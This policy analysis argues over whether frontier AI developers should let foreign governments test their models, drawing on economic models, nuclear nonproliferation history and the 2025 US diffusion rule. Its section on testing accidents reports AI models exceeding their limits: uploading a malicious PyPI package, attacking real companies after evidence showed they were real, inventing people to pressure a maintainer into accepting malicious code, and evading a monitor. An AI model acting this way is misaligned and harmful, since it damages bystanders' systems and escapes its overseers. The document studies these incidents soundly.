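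Estimates of the general lag vary more. Epoch AI found in May that, across many kinds of task, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for work that a model hasn't seen before.

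The average lag between closed and open-weight models is a poor guide to how quickly open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made such a jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. Open-weight developers can also delay releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety tests because the model had become better at finding and exploiting flaws. If more developers did the same, restrictions on closed models would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for longer.

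For some purposes, though, the delay is already over, because an older model is good enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases.

### Falling costs and growing demand

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses a simple economic model to explain why such delays end. In the model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, that cost tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, even if nobody's intentions have changed. Those enforcing the restrictions will tolerate only some of these actors,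 so they have to police a growing number of others and may eventually be unable to sustain the effort.

A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose five states value a capability at $1 billion, $300 million, $100 million, $30 million and $10 million, and it initially costs $500 million, so only one state would buy it. If the cost falls tenfold each year, three states would buy it after one year, at $50 million, and all five would after two, at $5 million. A control that doubled the cost at every point would delay each state's purchase by about three and a half months, and one that multiplied the cost by ten would delay it by a year.

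A tenfold yearly drop in costs is only an assumption, but costs do fall steeply. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later that did about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

Controls of this kind mainly affect actors who are close to deciding that a capability is worth its price. This suggests that excluding governments from testing does little to stop a major power, which will pay for another route, and makes little difference for a state with no interest in hacking anyone. Exclusion matters for the states in between, for which an official account would be by far the cheapest way to get the capability. Anyone who wants to exclude a government on these grounds should be able to explain why it belongs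 in that group.

Sytsma also recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of monitored actors rises. Hosted access fits this advice fairly well, since a developer that already logs ten testing accounts can log twenty with little extra work. Copies of the weights fit it badly, because each one needs a secure building and inspectors. Enforcement costs are therefore a stronger reason to tightly limit copies than to tightly limit accounts.

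Most importantly, Sytsma argues that governments should use the delay from restricting access to build defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since those things may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, that might mean laboratory supplies. Much of this work would fall to governments that have no early access, so a restriction that leaves them unprepared wastes part of the delay.

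### Defenders first

The usual plan is to use the delay to give defenders access before possible attackers. In Leicht's account, a developer with a dangerous new model gives it first to organisations that can use it to find and fix their own flaws, then to customers it trusts not to commit crimes, and perhaps to the general public only when the model is no longer the best. Anthropic began this way with Mythos in April 2026, giving access to a small group of mostly American companies. The White House later made the same argument for limiting foreign access.

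The plan makes sense for widely used software. If Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw before attackers discover it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people in countries that never saw the model. But it only works if the defenders are quick. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out the condition in a mathematical model of AI releases: the chosen defenders must put their protection in place before sophisticated attackers get an equivalent model by some other route, and before the public release. Commey treats both waiting times as random, with a constant chance of the event at every moment. The chance that the defenders win the race is then

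μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is 1 divided by the defenders' average time to deploy, and λ is 1 divided by the attackers' average time to find a substitute. Commey's baseline for the attackers is about 1.05 years. The deployment times below are illustrative.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Chance of success with six weeks' head start | With six months' |
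|---|---|---|
| One month | 72% | 93% |
| Three months | 35% | 74% |
| One year | 10% | 32% |

A six-week head start is useful to a browser maker that can ship a fix within a month, but it does very little for a hospital network that takes a year to update. Slow defenders need either a longer restriction or help working faster.

Restricting a model can also give attackers more time with its capabilities than defenders get, if attackers find a substitute sooner. Commey assumes that they do, and that distributed defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, take 1.43 years on average. After a year, attackers would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders 50%. The baseline numbers are assumptions, however, and defenders could be faster for a particular model.

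Commey adds that this alone is no reason to publish the weights. Publication also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can reverse it. Both drawbacks are much smaller when another government tests the model on the developer's servers. Opportunists gain nothing unless that government leaks, and the developer can close the account. The finding about delayed defenders therefore supports hosted access for more governments better than it supports open release. However, Commey's model leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders, which would worry supporters of restricted access most.

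The main objection to giving foreign governments access last is that they are defenders too. A ministry in Nairobi runs much the same operating systems and browsers as one in London, so a model that finds flaws in all of them threatens both. Some attackers are already using AI. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used it, mostly through closed models, to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber services, but the victims it describes are the kind of defenders that tend to get access last when it is granted by country.

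For global products, a defender of the queue would be mostly right to say that Nairobi doesn't need the model because it will get the fixes. But this is wrong for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, which no American company is likely to check. Commey similarly argues that additional maintainers of free software are valuable because they look after different code, in different languages and legal systems. Fixes can also be dangerous, as the attacks on Firefox showed, because an attacker can study a published fix to discover the flaw. A government that learns of a flaw only when the fix is published has to install the fix before attackers can use it to find the flaw.

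An excluded government could use an open-weight model instead. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, suggests using such models for first-pass filtering, drafting fixes, and working with private code that can't be sent to an outside company. This may not save money, because the user has to pay for computing power and engineers, and a weaker model may produce more false alarms for someone to check.

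Access to any model may help a badly defended ministry less than expected. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are sympathetic to governments without access, note that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins, and that the more urgent problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that cyber first responders were under strain after a run of critical flaws in October 2026 that people called "Black October". A ministry with a backlog of uninstalled fixes probably needs more technicians before it needs Mythos. A written briefing on which systems to update first would still help it, and the defenders-first argument gives no reason to withhold one.

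Governments are a harder case because they can be defenders and attackers at once. A developer deciding who gets access first can't treat a whole state as one user when its hospitals need protection and its intelligence service wants new ways to break into systems. The developer could instead deal with the civilian cyber agency, and require it to report every flaw to the software's maker as a condition of access. The agency might fail to report some flaws, but the developer would have logs of what the model had found and could check them against the reports the maker received.

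### Accidents in testing

Well-meaning testers can do harm too. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins during tests, three that it had disclosed in July and one that it had found since. In each test, Claude had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and it did. Nobody had told the model which systems were off limits, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

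In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying it as real.

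Anthropic first described these as mainly operational failures, in which the models reasonably took the internet for part of the exercise. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the faulty set-up. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so a government tester could hardly have known about it in advance.

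In AISI's accident, by contrast, the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The test had no live monitoring, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic only on 28 July, three days after the activity began. The team shut everything down within an hour, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

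If every tester has some chance of an accident, more testers will mean more accidents, but how they test seems to matter far more than how many there are. Anthropic's original review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI had unauthorised actions in one run out of twelve. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differed and Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, but the gap is very large. One careless set-up can also cause repeated trouble. In Anthropic's assessment, for example, the same outside partner had built all four tests.

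More testers can also mean more chances to discover a fault, and the summer's events give this some support. Anthropic looked for break-ins only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started its review two days later and had found three incidents by the following day, the earliest from April. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

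In both cases, disclosure or outside review led to the discovery, rather than another round of tests. A new government tester would therefore help everyone test more safely if it published its mistakes, but would only add to the risk if it kept them secret. That is a reason to make incident reporting a condition of access for existing and new testers.

Anthropic has already introduced a different kind of condition. After the incidents, it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new practices that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. As Anthropic describes them, testers should normally cut the test environment off from the internet, check that each task has a solution, state what the model may and may not attack, and run a monitor that can end the test. One monitor that Anthropic tested on the old transcripts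 missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning had treated the environment as simulated.

A government that can't yet meet these conditions should not run autonomous hacking tests. It could still have the developer run them in the developer's own sealed environment, or run only tests in which the model answers questions without access to tools.

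## What nuclear nonproliferation does and does not show

People who want fewer governments to have access to frontier models often call the problem "proliferation" and point to nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) compares the AI challenge facing the United States with the early nuclear era. The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected in the 1960s that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others would follow as the cost fell. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built them, and South Africa later gave them up. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

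States limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by refusing to share weapons technology. They also signed a treaty in which nuclear and non-nuclear states both made commitments, and they let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive facilities.

### The treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

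| Article | What members promise | Counterpart when a developer refuses a government a test |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or help other states make them | Close for a copy of the weights, weak for a hosted test |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states will not accept nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them | None: the refused government has promised nothing |
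| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states will accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear work, and no member will export nuclear material to them without such inspections | Reversed: the government without the technology is asking to do the inspecting |
| IV | Members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and will share equipment and knowledge for that purpose | None |
| VI | Members will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | None |

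Article I is stricter than people tend to remember. It bans the transfer of weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", so the United States may not hand a warhead to Britain any more than to Kenya. An AI version would stop developers giving their weights to allies too. It would be hard to stretch the article to cover a hosted test, though, because the tester never controls the weights and learns little about how to build a similar model. (Fine-tuning and inspection of internals come closer to the help with manufacture that Article I also forbids.)

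Article IV of the NPT supports the case for access. It requires members that can help others with peaceful uses of nuclear energy to do so, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". A health ministry that wants to know whether a new model can break into its hospitals' computer systems is asking for something quite similar. Anyone who cites the NPT as a reason to refuse is therefore relying on the treaty's restrictions and leaving out its duty to help.

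The nuclear powers have not done well on disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without consensus, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). But non-nuclear states at least have a written promise of disarmament and a regular conference where they can object when it isn't kept, while a government that can't test a frontier model has no such promise or conference.

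### A. Q. Khan and the trusted circle

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment consortium founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Urenco's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the form needed for reactors or bombs, were secret. Khan's employer had him translate some of the design documents. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and a list of companies that made the parts, and Pakistan used them to build its enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

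The designs leaked to Pakistan through a contractor, from three rich European democracies. Governments like these would be near the top of most lists of trusted AI partners. The later sales also show that a thief can become a supplier. If that happened with a model's weights, counting the official holders would understate how many people could lose or sell them.

A supporter of restriction could reply that stricter screening by nationality would have caught Khan, a foreign national whose home country wanted a bomb. That may well be right, but such screening would have done less to stop Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who came to Los Alamos with the British team and gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American bomb project during the Second World War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes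 from such spying that key AI ideas would leak to rivals even under security like that of Los Alamos.

Both men had design information, so their cases are much more relevant to weight transfer and inspection of internals than to ordinary hosted access. The cases are also a good reason to watch trusted insiders as closely as newcomers.

### India and the suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, responded by meeting in London the next year to agree on common export rules, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to refuse most nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that didn't accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. The rule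 applied to India, which has never signed the NPT and did not accept such inspections.

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from a restriction on nuclear exports after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspection, and it repeated its pledge not to test. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

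The suppliers can count this as a success, since decades of refusal gave them something to trade for inspections. Many Indians see it differently. Indian officials had long called the system "nuclear apartheid", in which the states that tested before 1967 wrote the rules for everyone else. The controls held back India's nuclear power industry but didn't stop the country from testing weapons in 1998. The suppliers made their exception when the United States wanted India as a partner, which suggested that the rule had always been partly political.

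Both readings are partly true, but a state subject to the restrictions is likely to adopt the second. Indian writers already apply it to AI. A 2026 commentary from IMPRI, an Indian think tank, compares private control of Claude Mythos with the years when the United States was the only nuclear power. Its author thinks that asking for fair access would be enough for a small island state, but not for an aspiring power such as India. ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, written as India sought access to the most capable American models in 2026, draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear deal and attributes the deal to a strategic push from the White House.

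Today's arrangements for testing AI models look more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group than the NPT, because the suppliers choose their customers and the customers have no vote. This can work while the suppliers control something that nobody else sells. But if a refusal looks political, the excluded state has a reason to find another supplier or build its own model, and it can do so without breaking any commitment.

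### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM destroyed large quantities of them. Iraq complained that the inspectors were spies, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that this was partly true. US intelligence had used the commission's remote monitoring system as cover for equipment that picked up Iraqi military communications.

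A developer who fears that a government's testers will spy therefore has a precedent. However, the United States did the spying, and its target was a country in the Global South. No proposal for restricting access to American models would exclude the United States. If the case is a reason not to let governments inspect things, it applies to the most powerful governments first.

The risk of spying also depends on how access is given. The spies in Iraq needed equipment inside the country, and the inspections gave them a way to bring it in. A tester who uses a model hosted by the developer brings in no equipment, but letting officials work in the developer's offices or connect their own machines to its servers would recreate more of the risk seen in Iraq.

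The Security Council responded in December 1999 by replacing UNSCOM, which had relied on staff lent by governments, with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN. But Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. During the four years without inspections, American and British intelligence agencies had little reliable information from inside the country, and they came to believe in weapons programmes that no longer existed. This shows that shutting out inspectors does harm, although better inspections might not have prevented the 2003 invasion, since inspectors were back by then. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) makes the related point, about both nuclear weapons and AI, that the worse a technology's possible consequences are, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about the worst case.

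### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Suppose Britain says it is dismantling a nuclear warhead and invites Norway to check. Norway can't look inside the warhead, because seeing the design would breach the NPT and expose British secrets. In 2007 the two countries began working on this problem, the first time a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had done so together.

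*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes an exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in June 2009. The countries swapped roles to avoid revealing sensitive information. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a nuclear weapon, and British inspectors represented "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

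The most important piece of equipment was an information barrier. A detector measured the radiation coming from a sealed container, and a small computer compared it with what Torland had declared. The inspectors saw only a green light for a match or a red one for a failure, and the device deleted the measurements immediately. Since a coloured light is easy to fake, the two countries designed the device jointly and made it simple to take apart and check.

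Torland also controlled almost everything else. Guards escorted the inspectors, covers hid sensitive objects, notepads were numbered, and the hosts took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors concluded with high confidence that they had tracked the declared object from start to finish, and the hosts were satisfied that they had kept their secrets. However, seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

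A second exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less smoothly. Norwegians acted as the inspectors, and the hosts, who had orders to put security first, wouldn't provide building plans or explain how the containers were made. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and couldn't work out a suitable inspection strategy. The two governments still concluded that foreigners could enter sensitive sites without compromising security. Together, the exercises suggest that hosts can keep secrets from inspectors, but that giving inspectors enough information to do their job is harder.

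### Verifying is different from possessing

Verifying a fact about a dangerous object, such as whether a container holds plutonium, is different from possessing the object, which means being able to use it. The Norwegian inspectors were learning to verify without any chance of gaining possession, and the British government thought this was safe enough to try at its own weapons establishment.

Hosted access to an AI model separates inspection from use less cleanly. The tester never possesses the weights but can put the model to work while the account is open, whereas an inspector could not use a warhead. A sealed test would be closer to the green light in warhead inspections. A government would supply questions, the developer would run them on its own servers, and a marking program that both sides had checked would report only a score. Officials would learn, for example, whether the model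 could break into a simulated hospital network without seeing the attack. This would give them more than a written briefing but less than hosted access, and would leave testers with almost nothing to misuse or distil.

A serious weakness of sealed tests is that they cover only the questions someone thought to include. The warhead exercises had the same weakness, since inspectors could confirm only what the host had declared. People who can talk to a model freely can follow up a strange answer. Sealed tests therefore suit known dangers, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, better than a search for unknown ones. They might be a sensible starting point for a government that the developer hardly knows.

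Norway and Britain didn't solve the "initialization problem" of proving that the object in the first container was a real bomb rather than a convincing fake. Likewise, a tester can't easily tell whether the model answering its questions is the one the developer plans to release. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights that doesn't reveal them but changes if anyone alters them. Somebody would still have to confirm that the server was running the matching file. For models that go on sale, testers can also repeat their questions after the launch and look for differences, although changes to the safeguards would complicate the comparison.

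Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about someone's motives, while confidence comes from evidence, and they argue that a verification system should produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other. This weakens a common argument for exclusion. A developer may not know whether to trust a particular ministry, but if it can limit and record what the ministry does, it doesn't have to rely on trust alone. It should monitor the ministry's requests as a whole as well as individually, since the 2010 paper warns that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. Distillation poses a similar risk, because many individually harmless outputs can together be used to train another model to imitate the original.

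### Where the comparison breaks down

The most basic difference is that model weights cost almost nothing to copy. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Khan's drawings were just as easy to copy, but Pakistan still had to buy parts, build a plant and enrich uranium, which took years. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run them. So the nuclear comparison probably understates the danger of weight transfer.

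*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a nuclear-style system might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Training a frontier model fits this description quite well because it takes huge data centres full of scarce chips. Stealing a trained model fits it badly, and testing one through an account doesn't fit it at all, since the tester acquires no asset to monitor.

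Another difference is that the NPT binds states, whereas private companies own the leading American models and decide when to release them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies to a US president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but notes that the harm from AI would come later, through the people who use the models. She quotes an essay by Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such a powerful, general capability. This matters a lot for testing before an ordinary launch, because a company that kept testers away from a model would soon sell that model to the public, which no nuclear power does with its warheads.

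*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. That may be good advice for the US government, but it is of little use to a country with no frontier developer to govern.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison most bluntly. It describes nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. It adds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI gains value gradually as its performance improves, and that most uses of AI are civilian. The point about civilian use seems right, and it makes refusing access more harmful to a government whose hospitals and banks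 will soon depend on the model. The point about control is weaker for unreleased models, since nobody can get an equivalent elsewhere until a rival catches up.

Defenders of the comparison mostly use it to argue for international agreements with independent monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and its inspectors as a model for governing advanced AI because they combine agreed rules with independent verification. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty under which countries would regulate frontier AI at home and accept international monitoring in return for access to imports of the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment because one to three companies dominate many steps in the production of AI chips, while 6 to 59 manufacturers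 make each of the items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

Neither proposal supports keeping governments out of testing. Belfield would build the monitoring agency partly from the existing network of national AI safety institutes, which test models. Belfield also concedes that critics could accuse the scheme, like the NPT, of unfairly dividing countries by whether they are allowed to have a dangerous capability. But an excluded country would at least know what it had to do to be admitted.

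Hatz offers a more modest defence, arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different, because it includes failures to learn from. One was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works in Hatz's review attributes the rejection to suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. Two decades later the NPT offered its members peaceful nuclear benefits and a promise of disarmament in return for restraint, and most of the world signed. No AI treaty makes such an offer. When a developer refuses a government access today, the government gets neither benefits nor a promise of disarmament and makes no commitment of its own, so it remains free to build the same capability or buy it from a rival.

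## Country tiers for model weights in the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

No treaty limits who may hold a frontier model's weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States tried to set such a limit by itself through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive goods, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. BIS had restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, but this was its first control on weights.

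BIS abandoned the rule four months later, just before companies had to start complying. The rule never had much practical effect, but it is a rare case of a government basing a list of countries on the security argument.

### Which weights the rule covered

BIS added category 4E091 to the US export control list to cover the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It used training compute as a rough proxy for capability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

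The rule includes a worked example of how to count. Take a simple network with N weights that trains on D pieces of data. For each piece, the network needs about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust its weights. So:

training operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights that trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With half the data it would need 6 × 10^25 and escape the control. (The model is made up.)

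The rule included a provision to keep developers from avoiding the threshold by distilling a small model from a large one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A small model distilled from a closed frontier model would therefore usually count as a frontier model itself.

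The rule exempted published weights. BIS thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because there is little reason to steal weights when better ones are free to download. The threshold would therefore have risen each time someone published a stronger model. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months, as recent estimates suggest, most closed models would have become exempt within a year.

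BIS also claimed authority over some weights made abroad. The same restrictions applied to any large enough closed model that a foreign developer trained on chips subject to American export rules, which covered nearly all chips suitable for such training. For example, a French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to give the Indian government a copy.

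### Who could hold a copy

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, including allies. BIS made an exception for entities based in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse a licence unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve it.

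People usually describe the rule as having three tiers. For chips, that is right. BIS presumed it would approve sales to the middle tier up to a quota for each country, worth roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in total through 2027. For weights, the tiers worked differently:

| Tier | Members | Could its own government or companies get a copy? | Could a company from a listed country keep a copy there? |
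|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | The United States and 18 partners | Yes, without a licence, if the facility was secure | Yes, on the same condition |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Switzerland and Kenya | Presumption of denial | Yes, on the same condition |
| Embargoed | About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Only with a licence |

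An Indian agency that wanted its own copy of the weights therefore faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one. The middle tier differed only in that American companies could store weights there. An American company could have kept the weights in its data centre in Nairobi, for example, but the Kenyan government could not have had its own copy.

The security conditions required the facility to meet the standards that American agencies set for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. Its main server areas could have no windows, and it needed either a constant guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection, and any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to go through a narrow,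 carefully reviewed interface. Holders had until January 2026 to comply.

These conditions addressed the risk of theft directly, but they helped only applicants from certain countries. A Swiss agency could have met all of them and still faced a presumption of denial.

### Why BIS wanted the control

Citing American intelligence assessments, Bureau of Industry and Security officials began by listing what people might use advanced models for: military and intelligence work, powerful cyber operations, helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

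The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued for restricting copies of advanced model weights abroad mainly because of the risk of theft. It wrote that sending a model abroad raised this risk even if the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls. BIS was more worried about weights than chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. A terrorist group that obtained one copy might have the model's full abilities permanently. BIS also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread.

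That is a reason to limit the number of copies in every country, and so is the greater risk of theft that comes with more copies. To justify a list of trusted countries, BIS also needed evidence that some countries would guard the weights better or use them more responsibly than others.

BIS gave two tests for a place on the list. First, the government had to have taken measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted to the wrong users. This is the only test that has much to do with theft. Second, the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests the United States shares with its allies, according to the part of the rule on chips, or in ways that had significant economic benefits, according to the part on weights.

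BIS published no findings about individual countries, so nobody outside the government can tell which test Poland or Switzerland failed. It also did not explain how a country could join the list. It created a second list, empty at publication, for governments that gave the United States security assurances, but joining it could only raise a country's chip quota. The intelligence agencies took part in the review, so BIS may have had good evidence that it kept secret, but an excluded government would still not have known what to change.

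### Four agencies ask for a model

Suppose the rule had taken full effect, and a Californian developer had an unreleased closed-weight model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that was better than any open-weight model. The civilian cyber agencies of the United Kingdom, Switzerland, India and Kenya each ask for a copy. All four then ask to test the model on the developer's servers instead.

| Agency | Its own copy of the weights | Hosted access |
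|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No licence needed, if the facility is secure | No new restriction |
| Switzerland | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No new restriction |
| India | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No new restriction |
| Kenya | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No new restriction |

The tiers restrict only where model weights can be held. BIS deliberately left other access open, writing that people everywhere could go on using even the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces. It told approved data centre operators that they could offer such access too. The government would ban them from doing so only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

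Leaving remote use alone was consistent with earlier American practice. In 2009 BIS had advised that a company selling computing power over the internet was providing a service and was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no controlled software or technology. (The US government took a different view of some remote access in 2026.)

Hosted access could have included some fine-tuning, which BIS mentioned as a legitimate use of a controlled interface. Inspecting the model's internals is a harder case because, under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. For weights, BIS waived this rule only for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places. An Indian official could have read the model's answers without a licence but would probably have needed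 one to examine the weights at the developer's office.

BIS, which wrote the strictest American control on weights, therefore considered hosted access an acceptable alternative. This is good evidence against the argument that the danger of extra copies justifies refusing all access. It is weaker evidence about the testing accounts that governments want now, because BIS was writing mainly about ordinary use of models in January 2025, when they were much worse at hacking than Claude Mythos is. BIS didn't discuss unreleased models or testers who work with the safeguards off.

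The rule also did not require developers to grant access. The Kenyan agency needed no licence to test the model, but the developer could still refuse it an account.

### Governments and companies

BIS's rules for model weights treated foreign governments and companies alike, classifying "entities" and "end users" by where they were headquartered. A ministry in London qualified for the exception on the same terms as a bank there, and a ministry in New Delhi faced the same presumption of denial as an Indian start-up.

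The rule's controls on model weights did not distinguish foreign governments from private companies, although BIS drew that distinction in one of its exceptions for chips. That exception, meant for manufacturers, covered only "private sector" users and excluded anyone acting for a foreign government and any company that a foreign government controlled.

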